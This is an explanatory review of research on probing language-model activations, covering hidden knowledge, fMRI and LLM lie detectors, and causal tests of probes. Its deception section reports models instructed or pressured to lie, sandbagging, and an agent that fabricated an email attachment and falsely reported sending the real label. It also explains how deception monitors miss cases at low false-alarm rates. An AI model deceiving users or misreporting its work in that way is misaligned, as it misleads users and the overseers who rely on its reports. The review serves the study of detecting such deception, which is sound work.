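A model computes its next-token probabilities from its last activations, so in principle those activations carry at least as much information as the probabilities, and the only question is how much more, if any. A comparison between activations and text could go either way. Anyone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can tell from the text alone that "Sydney" is wrong, so the strength of a text baseline depends on the classifier that reads the text.

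### The case for hidden knowledge

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the reply.

On trivia questions, the probe for one version of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities and 0.74 for P(True). The advantage was smaller for a version of Llama-3-8B, where the probe scored 0.83 and the probabilities 0.79. It was much larger on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests for gender stereotypes about occupations, where the probe for Mistral scored 0.92 and the probabilities 0.59. Orgad and colleagues did not compare the probes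 with a classifier that read the text. This could matter a lot on Winobias, because a model that relies on stereotypes will make mistakes on sentences that contradict them, and a classifier could identify those sentences from the text alone.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made the claim measurable. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. By its definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations does better on this measure than every score based on its output probabilities.

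One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows how four methods scored Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability | Probability adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
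| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.041 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly but gave all six answers a probability below 50%. If used to classify answers one at a time, it would have labeled all six incorrect, so "knowledge" here means only the ability to rank answers to the same question.

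The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best output score, which was always P(True), for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative margin was 14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma and 40% on average.

For 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the researchers added the correct answer by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. This is more impressive because the probe could have learned to detect likely answers, which would have led it to rank the added answers low. Its correct training examples were the model's first-choice answers, and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely answers more common.

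The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, though, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. The probe also used labelled answers, which none of the three scores did. The practical gain was small too. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, which rose to 22.3% when choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples and 23.7% when choosing the one the probe scored highest. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for P(True), the strongest of the three output scores.

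Labels may also explain part of the result in *Revealing economic facts* (2025). A linear model trained on a language model's activations, with a few dozen known values as labels, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. These labels could have corrected a consistent bias that remained in the written answers.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A model's answers can be useless even when its probabilities are informative. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the arguments were valid, and the other half had been made invalid by a single edit each. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe trained on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were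 not in the probe's training data.

This knowledge would seem hidden only to someone who looked at the answers alone, because the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also reflect it. The margin between these scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The model always answered "YES" because the margin was always above zero, but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, so a higher threshold would have separated most of them from the invalid ones.

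Fitting one new threshold on other forms of argument raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on zero.

The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model, but only 0.010 in a model with 4 billion weights and 0.008 in one with 8 billion. In the 4-billion-weight model, the probe corrected 52 of the model's 82 errors, but its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must have made about 30 new errors.

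Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is true of their logic task but doesn't explain Gekhman's result. Gekhman's team had already compared the probe with output probabilities, and changing the threshold wouldn't affect their measure because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

Villuri and colleagues also found a larger gap in another task, in which an ant follows moves on a grid and a sentence states where it ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone didn't indicate whether the sentence was true. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.118 before rounding. On routes of four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. The result on short routes is the paper's best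 evidence that activations can carry information the output lacks. Still, 0.704 is a modest score, and the comparison covers only the smallest model and has no published confidence interval.

The result was different when the models had to write a conclusion themselves. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for one using the activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. A stronger model's wrong answers usually look much like its right ones, so the ten features would probably be less useful for judging them.

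### How a strong probe can add almost nothing

Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 90 of the wrong ones break off in mid-sentence. A rule that labels every broken-off answer wrong and every other answer right is correct on 190 of the 200, or 95%. A probe that detects broken-off answers also scores 95%, but adding it to the rule doesn't improve accuracy. The rule misses only the ten complete wrong answers. If the probe also caught two of those without mislabelling any right answers, accuracy would rise to 96%.

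A fair test therefore trains one classifier on the output and another on the output plus the activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this for two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. In one task, models had to recall the catalogue codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a code that didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions. The output information included the text of the question and answer, the probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. The table shows the AUROCs.

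| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

In the first row, the activations alone do well, correctly ranking 9,438 of every 10,000 pairs of right and wrong responses. But the output ranks 9,889 correctly and the combination 9,905, so the activations add only 16 pairs. Most of the errors could be detected from the codes alone. A classifier that read only the codes reached 0.983, partly because the same code could appear in both the training and the test data.

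The gains on codes were small partly because there was little room to improve. Adding activations closed 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both models on codes, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. Llama often explained its choices, and when Li and colleagues added these explanations to the output information, its gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which was 17% of the remaining gap. With the explanations included, the activations closed a similar share of the gap in every case.

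A probe can also add little to a model's answer without just copying it. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a model's predictions for cancer patients had an AUROC of 0.846, and a probe on its activations scored only slightly higher, at 0.860. The probe did just as well after the researchers removed the direction in the activations that determines the model's answer, so other directions evidently held information about the outcome too.

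Small samples can make it hard to establish whether a model's activations improve predictions about its answers. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when a model's answers to physics problems would be sensitive to shortcuts. Adding activations to the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with 135 families of problems, the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

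### Beating a weak baseline

A probe can also seem to reveal a lot because the output it is compared with is a poor measure of what the model would answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers along that direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, choosing the highest-scoring answer was more accurate than choosing by output probability, by 10 to 32 percentage points on school science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. At face value, this means the models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

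However, the output score measured how probable the words of each answer were after the question, and the prompt never listed the options together. A correct answer in unusual words could score badly even if the model would have picked it from a list marked A to D. A fairer test would compare the direction with the model's choice from such a list.

The direction did not always do better than even this baseline. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most natural continuation of a passage, a direction fitted to 50 HellaSwag questions did better than the output probabilities in one model but worse in two others.

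The method also did not help with answers that a model had written itself. Armstrong and colleagues used the direction from the science questions to choose among five model-written answers to each trivia question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. The researchers attributed this to the different format of the answers.

The large gain on TruthfulQA is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the benchmark's correct answers deny a myth, so a direction fitted to 50 of its questions may partly detect the wording of such denials. A classifier trained on the wording of the same 50 questions would test this.

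### Predicting whether a model will know the answer

Some probes read a model's activations before it starts to answer and predict whether it will get the question right. This is different from judging an answer the model has given. Such a probe can succeed just by recognising hard questions. For example, it might learn that models usually fail on questions about small villages, but this wouldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question about a village.

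In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared a probe of this kind with classifiers that used a question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate.

The probe for Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, beat classifiers that used only the question by 21 to 25 points on two public question sets. Llama's margin was 5.7 times Qwen's on one set and 2.2 times on the other, which implies that Qwen's margins were roughly 4 and 10 points. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal. The question-only classifiers didn't use Llama's output probabilities, so even its large margin doesn't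 show that its activations reveal more than those probabilities do.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested five models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question in Arabic and in English. In three of the models, probes separated facts that the model usually got right from facts it never got right, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.95. Question length and subject popularity reached at most 0.60. The study did not include a control classifier trained on the question's words, which might have done better, because facts that one model didn't know were usually unknown to the others too.

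Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models have no large store of facts that they know but don't state, because the models gave no correct answer in eight attempts for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts, and the probe also classified these facts as unknown. Eight attempts are too few to establish this, since Gekhman's probe identified correct answers that had not appeared in 1,000 attempts. Aijaz's probe can't establish it either, because its training labels recorded whether the model produced the right answer. It would therefore classify a fact as unknown if the model had stored it but couldn't produce it.

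If a probe detects only how hard a question is, another model's activations should predict a model's errors as well as its own do. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Masked by Consensus* and found no advantage for a model's own activations on standard tests. They suggest this is because models largely agree on which questions they get right. Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong would be a better test of whether a model has private information about its own errors.

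Comparing two answers to the same question also removes the effect of the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used models that run the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of an answer, activations predicted whether it would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given the same text. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. But the activations still gave some information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

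That signal may not reveal every kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Some wrong answers formed a separate cluster that was easy to detect. Others had activations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. "Sydney" might be an error of this second kind, because a model will have learned many associations between Sydney and Australia.

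## Lying: decoding a gap between belief and assertion

A model that answers "Sydney" because it has learned a wrong association is mistaken, but it isn't lying. To lie is to assert something one does not believe, whether or not it is false. If a pupil thinks the Sun is a planet and tries to mislead a classmate by saying it is a star, the pupil is lying, even though the statement is true.

| Speaker believes the Sun is | Speaker says it is | Lie? |
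|---|---|---|
| A star | A star | No |
| A star | A planet | Yes |
| A planet | A planet | No |
| A planet | A star | Yes |

A perfect decoder of belief could not detect the lies in this table, because each belief appears once with an honest answer and once with a lie. A linear decoder that takes a weighted sum of a belief signal and an assertion signal would fail too. Suppose both signals are +1 for "star" and −1 for "planet". Each signal then averages zero over the two lies and over the two honest answers. The lies and the honest answers therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate them.

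A linear decoder that detects lies must therefore use activity that reflects either the mismatch itself or something that accompanies it. Liars have to keep the truth in mind while saying something else, which takes effort and creates a conflict between two answers. They usually want to achieve something by lying, and in many experiments they are also following a researcher's instruction to lie.

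### Where lying changes brain activity

In *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021) combined 45 fMRI studies of deception. They treated each location of peak activity reported in the studies as the centre of a small cloud of probability, then looked for places where the clouds overlapped more than expected by chance. They found seven clusters that were more active during deception than during honesty. Six were in the insula, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and the seventh was in the left superior frontal gyrus.

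These areas are not specific to lying. An earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues, which Meier and colleagues summarise, linked 10 of its 13 deception-related peaks to working memory, inhibitory control or task switching. In Harris's first experiment, the anterior insula was also more active when people honestly called a statement false.

The 45 studies also measured different things. In at least 26, researchers instructed people to lie, so the brain activity may partly reflect following that instruction. In at least eight others, participants told neither instructed nor natural lies. In one, they evaluated other people's lies, and in another they tested if-then statements. A 2008 study by Spence and colleagues included a useful control, subtracting the difference in brain activity between defying and complying from the difference between lying and telling the truth.

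### A money game with and without lies

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested whether a decoder trained on lies was detecting something other than lying. They scanned 40 people playing a money game and analysed the data from 33. The other seven made the same kind of choice on more than 90% of trials in at least one version of the game, which left too little variation to predict.

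Each volunteer, the sender, saw two ways of dividing money with another player, the receiver. For example, option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and option B the reverse. The receiver had to choose an option without seeing the amounts. In this example, the sender could write "Option A will earn you more money than B", which was a lie, or "Option B will earn you more money than A", which was true. The senders chose whether to lie, and they knew from the instructions that receivers usually followed the message, about 78% of the time.

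The control game had the same players, choices and payoffs, but the messages were "I prefer that you choose option A" and "I prefer that you choose option B". Senders could now recommend the selfish option without saying anything false about the money. They did so 61.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% when recommending it required a lie (*p* = 0.0074).

Lee and colleagues describe the control messages as having no truth value. This is debatable, since a sender who wants the $10 but writes "I prefer that you choose option B" may be insincere. But the insincere message would be the generous one, so insincerity could not explain why a decoder trained on lies would respond to selfish messages.

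The researchers trained a decoder on 32 people's whole-brain activity during the lying game, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for all 33 people. Holding out whole people prevented leakage between neighbouring trials in the training and test data, which may have occurred in Douglas's experiment. The table shows how well the same decoder worked in both games.

| Measure | Lies against honest messages | Selfish against generous messages in the control game |
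|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each person's averages | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| AUROC for single messages | 0.566 | 0.554 |

For the first row, the decoder compared two averages per person, one for each kind of message. The percentages correspond to 26 and 23 of the 33 people, so the games differ by only three people (*p* = 0.45). The scores for single messages were much lower, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

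The decoder's scores in the control game were reliably correlated with selfish choices (*r* = 0.084, *p* = 0.014 for single messages), and the decoder did no better than chance at separating lies from that game's selfish messages. It had therefore largely learned to detect selfish choices or something that goes with them, such as the arousal of breaking a social norm.

### Removing the selfish signal

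The researchers' remedy, dual-goal tuning, changes the decoder's weights so that they no longer predict choices in the control game. Let *b* be the original weights, with one number per voxel, and let *c* record how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. The new weights are

*w* = *b* − *λ* [(*c* · *b*) / (*c* · *c*)] *c*

With *λ* = 1, the formula removes all of *b*'s component along *c*. Lee and colleagues adjusted *λ* so that the decoder's predictions for the control game were at chance in people it had not been trained on.

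Suppose there are only two voxels, with *b* = (3, 1) and *c* = (1, 1). Then *c* · *b* = 4 and *c* · *c* = 2, so with *λ* = 1 the new weights are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). A selfish choice that raises both voxels by 1 used to add 4 to the score and now adds nothing. A lie that raises the first voxel by 2 and the second by 1 used to add 7 and now adds 1. Most of the lie's signal is gone, but what remains no longer depends on selfishness. The researchers also tried deleting every voxel that responds to selfish choices, which in this example would leave no voxels to decode from.

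In the real data, the tuned decoder's AUROC for lies was 0.560, almost as high as before. Its scores no longer correlated with selfish choices in the control game (*r* = −0.0067, *p* = 0.85). It also separated lies from selfish control messages, but only barely (AUROC = 0.533, *p* = 0.018). None of the three alternative methods achieved this.

The researchers then applied the same correction to small groups of voxels across the brain. The left occipital pole, which handles vision, no longer predicted lies well after the correction, but the superior frontal gyrus and part of the anterior cingulate still did.

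The remaining signal may not reflect the gap between belief and assertion either. Lee and colleagues note that senders may have worked out whether a message was true in the lying game but not in the control game, and that lying may require extra self-control. The comparison that produced the 0.533 also mixes messages from the two games, so that figure may partly reflect other differences between the games. Researchers could check this by comparing honest messages with generous control messages, because lying could not explain any separation between those two groups.

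### Individual verdicts and the courts

A test used on individuals may sometimes have to give an inconclusive result. Suppose a test correctly determines whether 24 of 32 people are lying, is inconclusive for seven and is wrong about one. Its accuracy is 75% across everyone tested, but 96% if the inconclusive results are excluded. A court would need both figures, because a test can look very accurate if it gives inconclusive results in the difficult cases.

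In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a US federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude fMRI lie-detection evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. Meier and colleagues report that the team behind a previous meta-analysis judged the existing findings insufficient to justify using fMRI to detect lies in high-stakes legal cases. Lee's results are another reason for caution, because an honest defendant may also have strong selfish motives and be highly aroused.

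### Probes trained on an instruction to deceive

One way to look for lies in a language model is to apply a truth probe to the model's own replies, as Bürger and colleagues did with their role-play scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, instead tried to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train such a probe:

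1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it to the model as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Ignore the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at a point where it could still become true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression probe to predict from the activations which instruction came first.

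Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading. The probes transferred impressively, since these situations are much more elaborate than the training examples.

However, the model doesn't lie in any of the training examples. The label only records which instruction it received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label would match whether the model actually lied, if both instructions are equally common:

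agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₔ]

Here *d*ₕ is how often the model lies after the honest instruction, and *d*ₔ is how often it lies after the deceptive one. If these rates are 2% and 90%, the agreement is ½ × (0.98 + 0.90) = 94%. If the model obeys the deceptive instruction only 40% of the time, the agreement falls to 69%. If it always obeys both instructions, the agreement is 100%, and we cannot tell from the data whether a probe has learned to detect lies or instructions.

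Bajwa and Poesio trained similar probes on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar, which has 27 scenarios, but only 0.706 on Roleplaying, which has 371. Goldowsky-Dill's probe for the 70B model had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the 8B model's lower score is due to its size.

In the AI Liar test, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the background information in the prompt makes one of them deceptive, whereas in the Roleplaying test the background is the same and the answers differ. The small model's probes therefore worked well when detecting a deceptive context was enough, as in their training data, but much less well when they had to tell the answers apart by their content.

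### New kinds of lie

Some newer benchmarks define lies by comparing a model's reply with what it says in other circumstances, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of lying. MASK has one prompt that establishes what the model takes to be true and another that puts pressure on it to lie. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them:

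- The model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful intention.
- The model faces a similar pressure and picks an answer that it does not pick when the pressure is absent.
- In the "convincing game", the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

Natarajan and colleagues tested instruction-trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of replies, including several from these two benchmarks. Besides the default instructions, they tried instructions tailored to 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and concealment. The table shows the AUROCs for the five tests they discuss in most detail.

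| Test | Default instructions | Best tailored instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best instructions for each test after seeing the results. When they used separate data to choose a single probe for all ten tests, its average AUROC was 0.721. Probes trained on each test did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished honest from deceptive replies, but the instruction-trained probes missed much of it. The probes trained on each test may also have relied on cues specific to that test.

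The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. But probes that detect which role the instructions assign would produce the same result.

One of their examples supports this second explanation. A prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant omitting or downplaying information. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie. This could explain the AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's known facts, which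 means the probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) removed the instruction to lie from some of the tests. In the spontaneous condition, Llama-3.1-70B received a fact and a scenario with an incentive to hide it, and another model judged whether the reply was deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on these replies, and one trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed replies. An instruction to deceive can't explain the 0.918, since the spontaneous scenarios contained none. But the scenarios that produced deception may have had stronger incentives than those that didn't, so the probe could have been detecting the incentive rather than the deception.

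Luikham counted both fabrications and omissions as deceptive. An omission can mislead without being a lie, because the speaker may assert nothing false. Probes were trained on instructed replies to label each as fabrication, omission or honesty. When tested on spontaneous replies, they recognised 99.5% of the honest ones, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

### A high AUROC with many missed cases

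Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one case, a user asked an agent to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. An automated judge compared such reports with records of what each agent had seen and done.

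The researchers trained a probe to detect explicit false claims in these transcripts. Its AUROC was 0.979 on 37 transcripts with such claims and 295 without. The table shows how many of the 37 it caught at three false-alarm rates, measured on individual neutral turns.

| False alarms on neutral turns | Transcripts with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

AUROC can be high even when a few honest cases score above most deceptive ones, because those few account for only a small share of the honest-deceptive pairs it compares. Keeping false alarms very rare requires a threshold above nearly all of those high-scoring honest cases, and a monitor with that threshold misses most of the deception.

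Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be too high if deception is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports contain a false claim, and a monitor catches 57% of these but flags 2% of the honest reports. It will flag about six false reports and 20 honest ones. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers therefore mostly use a lightweight probe to decide which cases to pass to a classifier that needs more compute.

The AgentDecept probe also can't have detected a gap between an agent's beliefs and its assertions. The transcripts came from Gemini agents, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded while that model processed the transcripts. GLM's activations may reflect that a report contradicts the earlier record, but they don't measure what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

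### False statements that are not lies

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report the closest language-model equivalent of Lee's control game. They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play. The probes were applied to replies that resembled lies but deceived nobody. In the recital task, for example, the model played an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Every reply counted as honest, so the table shows false-alarm rates.

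| Task | Replies flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, recital | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line | Under 36% |

The probes flagged nearly all of the harmless recitals, so they evidently respond even when there is no attempt to mislead. They don't respond to every deceptive line either, since they flagged far fewer translations and paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues suggest the probes may be detecting role-play, factual errors or deception as a topic. A better test would add matching true replies, such as an actor reciting a true line. If the probes flagged those just as often, they would be responding to the format of the task rather than to the falsehood.

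von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, controlled for the instruction instead. They gave models personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many failed to flag falsehoods reliably, particularly when the right and wrong answers followed the same persona prompt. The researchers found that many of the probes strongly tracked whether a reply complied with the instructions or how likely it was. It is less clear that a model playing a conspiracy theorist is lying when it repeats the character's views, so a probe that does not flag them may not be wrong.

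These controls remove the attempt to mislead or hold the prompt constant, whereas Lee's keeps the selfish motive and removes the false claim. None of the language-model benchmarks described above appears to include such a control. Researchers could build one by giving a shopping assistant a commission on product A, which is more expensive than product B. In one version the assistant would have to write "A is cheaper" or "B is cheaper", and in the other "I suggest A" or "I suggest B". If a probe trained on the first version also separated the two suggestions in the second, it would be detecting the choice to earn the commission at least as much as the lie. Researchers could then apply dual-goal tuning directly, using activations in place of voxels.

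## Readable or used: tests of cause

A decoder can succeed even if the brain or model makes no use of the information it detects. The noise of a laptop's fan, for example, reveals whether the laptop is working hard, but none of its programs depends on the noise. Getting from a successful decoder to a claim about how a person or model reaches a verdict takes three steps:

1. A decoder can predict from the recorded activity whether a person or model takes a sentence to be true.
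2. If so, the activity represents that verdict.
3. The represented verdict guides what the person or model says and does.

Accuracy and AUROC support only the first step.

### From decodable to represented

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the claim that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. Evidence for a representation must therefore include evidence that the system can use the information, which decoding alone doesn't provide.

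The dictum fails even for linear classifiers, because they too can exploit information that the brain never uses. Ritchie and colleagues take their examples from vision, where other methods have established what many areas do. In one fMRI study, accuracy at decoding motion was 86% in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% in V5, which specialises in motion. Most V5 cells respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of V1 cells. Choosing the brain's motion area by decoding accuracy alone would therefore have given the wrong answer. Failed decoding can also mislead. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that some areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but fMRI decoders can't recover this.

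The decoder can also use a code that the brain does not. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The same could happen with truth. A system might represent that the Sun is a star and that the sentence contains the word "planet" without comparing the two, and a flexible enough decoder could make the comparison itself.

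Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that one layer of an artificial network may separate two groups of inputs perfectly while a later layer maps both groups to the same values. A probe on the earlier layer would then score 100% on a distinction that has no effect on the output.

Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough to show that a decoder's predictions match people's behaviour, because information the brain doesn't use can be correlated with information it does. They prefer tests in which the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in a way that follows from a psychological theory. For example, people should respond faster on trials where their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary, and two studies have found this. The test would need care with truth judgements, because a decoder that had only learned to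 detect response speed would also pass it.

### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If "dog" got the label for verbs, it kept that label in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

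A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was about as accurate on the real labels as the first, but it could have done nearly as well by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

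A version for truth probes could give each city a random label, so that all sentences about Paris count as "true" and all sentences about Bhopal count as "false". Researchers could then test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. Giving each sentence its own random label would be useless, because no probe could predict the labels of unseen sentences.

Control tasks are still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was the least prone to learning the task by itself. The objection seems right, because activations that identify a word also contain what a probe needs to look up its random label. High selectivity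 shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model extracts it.

### Adding and removing a direction

Testing use requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers do this in two main ways. If *x* is a vector of activations and *r* is a direction of length 1, they can add some amount *α* of the direction,

*x*′ = *x* + *αr*

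or remove whatever the activations already contain along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

If *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (5, 0), the score *r* · *x* is 3. Adding 2*r* gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the score to 5. Removing the direction gives (3.2, −2.4) and a score of 0, so a probe that uses *r* can no longer distinguish this statement from any other.

| Intervention | If the verdict changes | If it stays the same |
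|---|---|---|
| Adding | Later layers respond to the direction | They may ignore it, or the push was too weak or in the wrong place |
| Removing | The verdict depended on something along the direction, or the removal did other damage | Later layers may ignore the direction, or the same information remains elsewhere |

### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether Llama-2-13B labels a statement true or false. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request to label it TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the statement true. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement, and those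 just before the answer. The first group probably identifies the city and the last encodes the answer, so they considered the middle group the most likely to encode the statement's truth value.

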